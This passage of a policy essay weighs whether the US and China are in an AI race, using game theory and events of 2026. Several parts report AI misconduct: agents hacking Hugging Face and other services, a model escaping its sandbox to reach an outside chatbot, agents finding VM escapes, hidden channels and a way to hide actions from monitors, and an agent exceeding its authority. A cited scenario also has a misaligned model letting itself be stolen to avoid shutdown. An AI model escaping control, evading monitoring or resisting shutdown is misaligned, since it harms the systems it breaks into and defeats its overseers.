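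Talk of a race can also make the prize look bigger. With the same risks, a government that values winning at 13 instead of 10 expects 6.5 from racing against a restrained rival, which is more than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. The government is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring it that the rival will hold back no longer helps.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also think AI competition is a stag hunt. They contrast it with the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Race talk works differently in chicken because the best reply to a driver who will never swerve is to swerve, so a government might boast about racing to make its rival give way. The worked game becomes chicken if a lone racer runs a modest risk and a second racer makes catastrophe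 almost certain, for example with q at 0.3 and p at 0.95. Boasting is then a rational tactic, but it is disastrous if both governments try it.

The spread of the race idea in Washington is fairly well documented. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety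 tests before powerful models were released, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, has tracked the same argument in debates about antitrust law and data privacy. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on officials and policy experts, who see AI as a matter of national security because it has military as well as civilian uses.

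A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who issue these warnings are sincere. A stronger reason for doubt is that US officials who all wanted to win the "race" defined it differently, and so supported opposite policies. Officials under President Biden wanted to reach AGI before China, so they restricted chip exports. David Sacks, as an adviser to President Trump, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Sriram Krishnan, another Trump adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

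Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, his 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

So far there is much better evidence that race talk has changed American policy than that it has changed China's. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks the language deepens mistrust on both sides. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained about the first line of the American AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. These are informed opinions, but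 neither includes an example of a Chinese decision that race talk changed.

American actions have probably mattered more than American words. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about AI misuse became a policy of reaching AGI first and slowing China down, which led to the October 2022 chip controls. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that those controls sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. American officials can then cite the new chip factories as proof that China is racing.

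### What China's government seems to want

Chinese policy documents treat AI mainly as a way to strengthen the economy. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, promotes the use of AI across many industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to a particular path. Even that phrase may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

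The government's actions mostly fit these documents. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in an essay for The Wire China, report seeing no sign of large investment in a Manhattan-type project and say that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says there is some interest in AGI, but that it isn't driving Party policy or private investment.

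Beijing has also been reluctant to buy American chips. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that none had been sold. A government in a hurry would presumably have taken the chips. But a government that expected a long contest might refuse them to protect its own chipmakers, so Beijing's reluctance is stronger evidence against a sprint than against a long race.

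Other evidence suggests that Beijing does see a contest. Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* reports that at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping urged China to "secure a competitive edge in AI". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, point to an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

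Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by pointing out that Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is small, and Alibaba has announced more than $53 billion of investment. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that bans on advanced chips were the problem and money never had been.

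Official statements are also hard to interpret. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* notes that China talks about racing much less than the United States does, and attributes this partly to conviction and partly to diplomatic strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that Beijing makes policy behind closed doors, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules.

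China probably had no crash programme for superintelligence in 2025 or early 2026, but the evidence for this is a weaker guide to 2027. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese leadership to "wake up" to AGI, and its behaviour before then might look much as it does now. Graylin, who thinks Chinese AI companies act largely on their own, accepts that the state can redirect them when it sees a critical national interest. A government that wants AI in every factory could also pursue superintelligence, since it has a use for better models.

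Much of this case comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the essay in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's article. These works shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another, though the overlap doesn't make their evidence wrong.

### Inventing AI and using it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their forecast that AI's effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their work, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing new methods, developing products, and the spread of those products as people first try them and then adapt to them. Each stage moves at its own pace. A company may train a model that is excellent at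 diagnosis, but a hospital still has to test a product built on it, train its staff, change its routines and work out who is liable for mistakes. A country that is six months ahead in models may therefore have no lead in using them in its hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual comparison with nuclear weapons, except for military AI. For accidents with ordinary AI products, they prefer nuclear power as the comparison. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because reactor accidents harmed people nearby and the backlash held the industry back. If AI is similar, a careless developer will be held back by a backlash at home, and the safety-performance tradeoff is weaker than most race models assume.

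The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about the rise and fall of great powers. As ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises it, a country that wants to lead the world has to spread general-purpose technologies through its economy, and inventing them isn't enough. One of his main examples is the United States, which overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly by spreading machine tools across many industries.

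Armies have to adopt technology too, and a lead of a few months in developing models is of little use to an army that takes longer than that to approve one. Graylin writes that a new model can take more than 12 months to get through the Pentagon's security accreditation. He cites reports that American planners of recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old.

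If advantage depends on use, rivals have time to copy an invention before it changes the balance of power. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same comparison and predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. But it makes an exception for an advantage that is immediately decisive, which is the kind Aschenbrenner and other advocates of racing have in mind.

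People who think diffusion matters most disagree about who is ahead. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen calls China's strategy "diffusion-forward". Graylin notes that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times. Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. The download count doesn't settle this, since many downloads come from outside China and people may download a model without using it productively.

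Graylin also has his own version of the stag hunt, in which superintelligence is the stag and practical uses of AI are the hares. He considers the worst outcome for the United States to be hunting the stag alone while China collects hares. In a stag hunt, a lone hunter fails because catching a stag takes two people. The analogy therefore assumes that one country can't build superintelligence by itself, which nobody has shown. Graylin concedes that the national-security side of the competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

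### What the progress of 2026 shows

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers decades, so one year of rapid progress in AI models can't refute it. They expected models to improve faster than the economy could absorb them, and Narayanan warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, accepts that diffusion is slow and that models are less reliable than their capabilities suggest, but argues that the original essay understates how much AI could change human life.

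Some uses of AI need hardly any diffusion, which is the harder problem for the diffusion argument. A developer that builds a good automated researcher can use it the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators. Amodei claims that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which is a use of this kind. If he is right, a lead could grow inside one company while most of the economy barely changed. But most of the evidence so far comes from the companies themselves, and faster research doesn't prove that a lead will become decisive.

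Cyberattacks are another example, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything. Hugging Face didn't need to install OpenAI's agents for them to attack it in July. The incident is evidence that AI can cause harm without diffusion, but the economic damage was too small for it to be evidence that such harm can be huge.

Other events of 2026 support the view that leads are brief. Some Americans took the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that the United States was winning. Graylin replies that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched it on new benchmarks. But OpenAI is American too, so this is weak evidence of how long China would need to catch up.

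None of this removes the danger of losing control of AI, which doesn't depend on one country getting far ahead.

### What follows for slowing down

If China isn't racing to superintelligence, the main objection to regulating American developers is much weaker. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a view shared by both American parties, that no rule should hamper the country's ability to outcompete China. Graylin answers that China's AI industry is already among the most heavily regulated in the world, and that sensible American rules on safety, privacy and security wouldn't slow the country down. The second claim is too optimistic, since a rule that makes a developer delay a dangerous model does slow that developer down. But the delay is less of a disadvantage if no rival is rushing to exploit it.

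The case for an emergency treaty also weakens. There is less need to restrain a rival that isn't racing, and if the effects of AI take decades to arrive, governments can deal with many of them through ordinary laws. But a treaty should be easier to get, because China would be giving up something it isn't pursuing. A ceiling like the one in Plan A would leave plenty of AI for Chinese factories to use. Both governments would also find it easier to sign before either had invested heavily in a race.

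The critics disagree about how much is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will bring sudden catastrophe, so they see little reason for an emergency slowdown. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the stakes could be enormous. Transformer quotes his warning that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction", which makes sense only if AI could be dangerous enough for that to happen. Someone who agrees with him that China isn't racing can still want to slow AI down, and has one less reason to think a slowdown is impossible.

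The best reply to all of these critics is that companies are racing each other, whatever their governments intend. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agree that the race to AGI is real, but write that it is among American companies, which use China as the justification. Beijing's preference for factory robots won't make Anthropic feel safe slowing down if Anthropic expects OpenAI to carry on.

A race among American companies should be easier to stop than one between states, because the US government has authority over all the leading companies and could impose the same delay on each. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks it won't do so without first reaching an agreement with China. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he argues that Washington leaves the companies alone largely because of its rivalry with China. If China isn't racing, the obstacle is political rather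 than strategic. Congress could act without an agreement, but it may refuse until someone convinces it that China won't take advantage.

Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other too, and some of them want AGI. According to Graylin, DeepSeek's success surprised Beijing as well as Washington. A race to superintelligence could therefore start in either country before its government decides to enter one.

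## What developers and governments have done under competition

People draw different conclusions from race models mainly because they make different assumptions about how much winning is worth, whether being careful slows development, what a rival will do, and whether each side can check what the other is doing.

| Position | Value of winning | Does care cost time? | What the rival will do | Can each side check the other? |
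|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Decisive | Yes, and the danger doesn't justify the delay | Race whatever the United States does | No |
| Spend the lead | Decisive | Yes, so the leader needs a head start | Race until it is clearly behind, then perhaps negotiate | At home first, abroad later |
| Verified slowdown | Decisive, if the winner keeps control | Yes, several years | Hold back if it can see others doing so | Yes, mainly by tracking chips |
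| Deterrence | Decisive | Matters little to the argument | Sabotage any bid for dominance | Well enough for spies to notice a project |
| Misdescribed race | Smaller, and slow to arrive | Less than most models assume | Concentrate on using AI widely | Less necessary |

The events of 2026 provide evidence on two common claims: that competition makes developers and governments less careful, and that rivals can't agree to slow down. They can't show how much winning the race is worth, since nobody has won.

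### Pledges under pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

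This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a very small lead takes very few precautions when capabilities are public. Under Anthropic's new policy, the decision to pause likewise depends on the company's lead as well as on how dangerous its model is. Anthropic argues for caution more publicly than most developers, so competition can probably change other developers' policies if it can change Anthropic's.

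But a pledge is only a statement of intent, and Anthropic did halt some of its work that summer, after promising less.

OpenAI's pledge is harder to interpret. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to pause development until it could build better controls if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines those levels, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026).

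OpenAI said the new framework would cover training as well as release, and it had already added monitoring, so the rewrite may make the rules stricter. But a company's commitment to its rules is weak if it can rewrite them just as they start to matter.

### What the companies paused

The main reason for the pauses was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

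| Company | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, with runs resuming case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
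| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as Reuters reported on 28 September |

None of these pauses was a complete halt. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work. Its *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted, and the company began releasing Astra less than a week later. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

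OpenAI paused training in September after a model in training found a way out of an offline copy of the web that the company had built for it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and hidden channels agents could use to communicate. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, with no access to the live internet.

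In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. This is good evidence for the safety-performance tradeoff, at least for these precautions. It is also evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept this tradeoff without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

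### Do short pauses contradict the models?

The pauses contradict models like the one in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which competition reduces precautions to the bare minimum. They fit better with a model in which a developer can take a little more care without giving up the race.

In the low-risk version of the worked game, two developers who both race each have an expected payoff of 3.85. Suppose one of them takes a short pause, which lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 48 percent. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30 percent to below about 27.6 percent. If the developer thinks the risk is 60 percent, a reduction of about 1.4 percentage points is enough.

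A long pause is much harder to justify. If it lowers the developer's chance of winning to 20 percent, the developer's expected payoff is at most 2.8, even if the pause eliminates all danger. That is worse than racing when the risk is 30 percent. If the risk is 60 percent, the pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to about 21 percent or less.

A race model can explain why companies would pause for days or weeks after an alarming incident and then resume. The July attack gave OpenAI reason to think the risk was higher than it had believed. Before the attack, it hadn't monitored all the training runs in which models used tools, and afterwards it required monitoring for all such reinforcement learning runs with its stronger models. A company that stayed paused while a rival overtook it would be a better test of the race model, but none of the training pauses lasted long enough for that.

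OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a planned product. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it too. OpenAI could also still use what it had learned to build the next model, so if automated research decides the race, a developer loses very little ground by cancelling a release.

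Companies also have reasons to pause that most race models leave out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer whose agents break into other companies' systems can lose customers and face lawsuits and investigations long before anyone builds superintelligence. It therefore has a selfish reason to prevent incidents that people will notice, but not necessarily dangers that come without warning.

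Outsiders also have few ways to judge how much safer the pauses made OpenAI's systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

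### What rival developers have agreed

Developers who worry that a long pause would make them lose the race could pause together. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

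They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause later but didn't want one now.

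The statement shows that many people at rival companies want to be able to slow down together, but not what kind of game they are in. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint, and signing doesn't show whether a developer would hold back if it were sure its rivals were doing the same.

Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that companies start slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. That promise is more useful than general support because outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived and what access they have.

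Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A single company that stays out can weaken an agreement among the rest, just as one unsafe developer can win the short race in Han and colleagues' model.

### Competition law as an obstacle

American companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on cooperative research gives companies only partial protection.

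On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to people who pay for AI subscriptions.

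The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

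The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The lawsuit could discourage companies from talking to each other even if none of them broke the law. Developers in a stag hunt need assurances from each other, and the plaintiffs present such assurances as evidence of an illegal agreement.

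AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

This suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly could save money while keeping their customers, whether or not they fear the technology. A broad exemption could therefore protect an ordinary cartel, but a narrower one could cover only agreements that officials had approved and could supervise. The government could also order every company to delay by the same amount, which would require no agreement between competitors.

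### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the companies got instead of an exemption or a law. The Associated Press and others reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee on each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

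The accord has the advantage of including Meta. But better controls don't necessarily slow AI development, because a company could satisfy its auditor while improving its models as fast as it can. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise with no penalty for breaking it gives them little reason to change. In a stag hunt, the auditors could help by convincing each company that its rivals were being careful, provided the companies could see one another's results.

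### Washington's refusal to slow down

The US government has been less willing to slow down than some of the companies it oversees. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful managing. In the same speech, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for all AI.

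Even so, his administration has delayed American models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to some versions after officials concluded that it had similar capabilities. Nolan writes that the administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency.

These delays show that a government can accept a loss of speed even while it says it is racing, and that Washington can slow releases without first reaching an agreement with Beijing. But the delays applied to the use of finished models and didn't directly limit how fast companies could train new ones.

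### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit in Washington to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue".

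In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue between the US and China should help prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

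The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argues that this has "nothing to do with competition" and American laboratories still need to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

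Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding guidelines updated in September 2025, also lists loss of control as a risk. In July, Xi had said that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing countries build their own AI.

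Chinese leaders therefore recognise at least some of the dangers that Amodei describes. But none of these statements commits China to slowing down, and a country that is behind could benefit from international rules even if its leaders did not fear AI. Chinese leaders would also find it hard to welcome Amodei's version of pacing, because he combines it with tighter chip controls and a larger American lead.

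The talks are evidence against the strongest claim, that the two governments can't agree on anything about AI, since they have reached agreements while competing over chips. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But the two governments have mostly agreed on measures that don't require either side to slow down, which countries would accept even in a prisoner's dilemma over speed.

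It is still unclear whether China would accept a verified slowdown. The best way to find out would be an offer from Washington, but one is unlikely because Trump opposes international rules. The two presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Besides AI, they had tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

### Using the race against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. Its supporters think every month gained does more for national security than any safety rule could. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban didn't become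 law.

The phrase "mutually assured deregulation" describes what happens if several countries reason this way. Each gives up safeguards to get ahead of the others, and all of them end up in more danger. Abiri accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation is a bad way to achieve it. He disputes three assumptions:

- **Extra speed produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.
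- **Less regulation means faster innovation.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that some companies say well-designed rules streamline their work.
- **Faster development makes a country safer.** He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then to spread the ability to make bioweapons, and eventually to produce AGI that nobody can control.

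If a lead disappears within a year or so, a country shouldn't permanently give up its safety rules to get one. But a small lead is easier to lose, so a rule that causes a few months of delay could let a rival get ahead. Test scores also don't measure how many months apart two countries are.

The claim about innovation is the weakest. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation is about environmental rules. He cites a review of that research that found generally small effects on competitiveness. A car company can design a cleaner engine while still selling its old ones, but an AI company may have to stop a training run until it has fixed a security problem. OpenAI's account of its costs and delays shows that serious precautions can slow a developer down considerably. A law requiring the same precautions would probably have the same effect.

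Abiri's argument about uncertainty is stronger. The government restrictions of 2026 delayed American models without giving companies clear rules to plan for. Clear rules set in advance might have caused less delay, and companies could have designed their tests to satisfy them.

His conclusion can also hold if regulation slows a country a little. Like a short pause, such a rule can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough. If the rule covers every American developer equally, the main competitive disadvantage is whatever ground they lose to China.

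## How much a lead is worth, and what slowing would cost

Losing some ground to China is a serious problem for the United States only if a lead of a few months decides who dominates, or if China would then overtake the United States. Advocates of full speed usually assume both. The first assumption depends mainly on whether automated AI research would turn a small lead into a huge one. The second has become easier to check, because researchers have estimated how far behind Chinese models are and how much they gain from American work.

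### How automated research could enlarge a lead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If AI speeds up their research, as in *AI 2027*, three months of work produces more and more progress, so the gap between their systems grows.

How far a lead grows depends on whether the speed-up from automated research can sustain itself. More efficient software lets a developer run more automated researchers on the same chips, and they can make the software more efficient still. But the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research the developer can do. Whether later doublings come faster or slower then depends on how much more research each one needs than the one before.

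| | Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research | Each doubling needs 3 times as much research |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first three doublings | 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months | 6, 9 and 13.5 months |
| Leader's software after 6 months | 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's | 1.4 times |
| Leader's software after 22 months | 9 times as efficient | 1.2 times |

AI does the research in both cases, but a three-month lead becomes enormous in one and slowly fades in the other. Companies' reports that AI speeds up their work don't show which case applies, because a developer can work much faster than it did without AI even while each improvement is getting harder to find.

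Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments. If they have to wait for them, doubling efficiency might yield only 1.4 times as much research, and progress would then slow down even in the first case.

Copying also limits how much a lead is worth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. Once a developer has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. Epoch AI still doubts that the gains from copying make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

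A country also needs factories, power stations and weapons to turn better software into power over a rival. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and putting them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. He thinks this could work if AI stays ordinary, but that a lead in robots would matter much less if American models reached superintelligence first.

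### When rivals are a month apart

*AI 2027* has a single American leader, OpenBrain. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the same timeline, but two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind.

None of the American companies thinks it can risk slowing down. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 percent, but it can't rule out that its next model has the same hidden problem. It continues development anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. Elaris at first avoids a method that lets models reason more efficiently but in a form people can't read. It falls behind, then adopts the method with the help of NeuroMorph's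 safety research. The two companies later merge.

DeepCent closes its much larger gap by theft. OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. After the US president orders OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off, the United States falls behind China for the first time.

The scenario's events are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often leads change hands. But they show two ways to lose a lead that automated research is enlarging. A thief can take all of it at once, or a government may have to switch off the leader's best system because it is unsafe. Having several companies close together helps in the second case. In the scenario, the US government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy.

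### Three questions that change the strategy

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, argues that American strategy should depend on three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain uneven and level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, four of them with superintelligence.

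| Catching up | China | Suggested American strategy if superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls as far as possible, and perhaps seek mutual restraint |
| Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down alone where safety requires it |
| Easy | Racing | Stay near the frontier, but prepare for AI-enabled attacks and work with China to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states |
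| Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, while watching for a secret Chinese project |

If AI levels off, emergency programmes make less sense, and it becomes more important to spread American AI through the economy and among allies.

The framework shows why people who agree about the danger of AI can still support opposite policies. A national crash programme is reasonable in the first row and nearly useless in the third, where rivals would soon copy whatever it built. The answers can also change. The Foreign Affairs article predicts that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

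The article discusses whether catching up is easy, and acknowledges that governments can make it somewhat easier or harder, for example through export controls. The leader's pace also matters, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. If China stays close by copying, an American slowdown should slow China too.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

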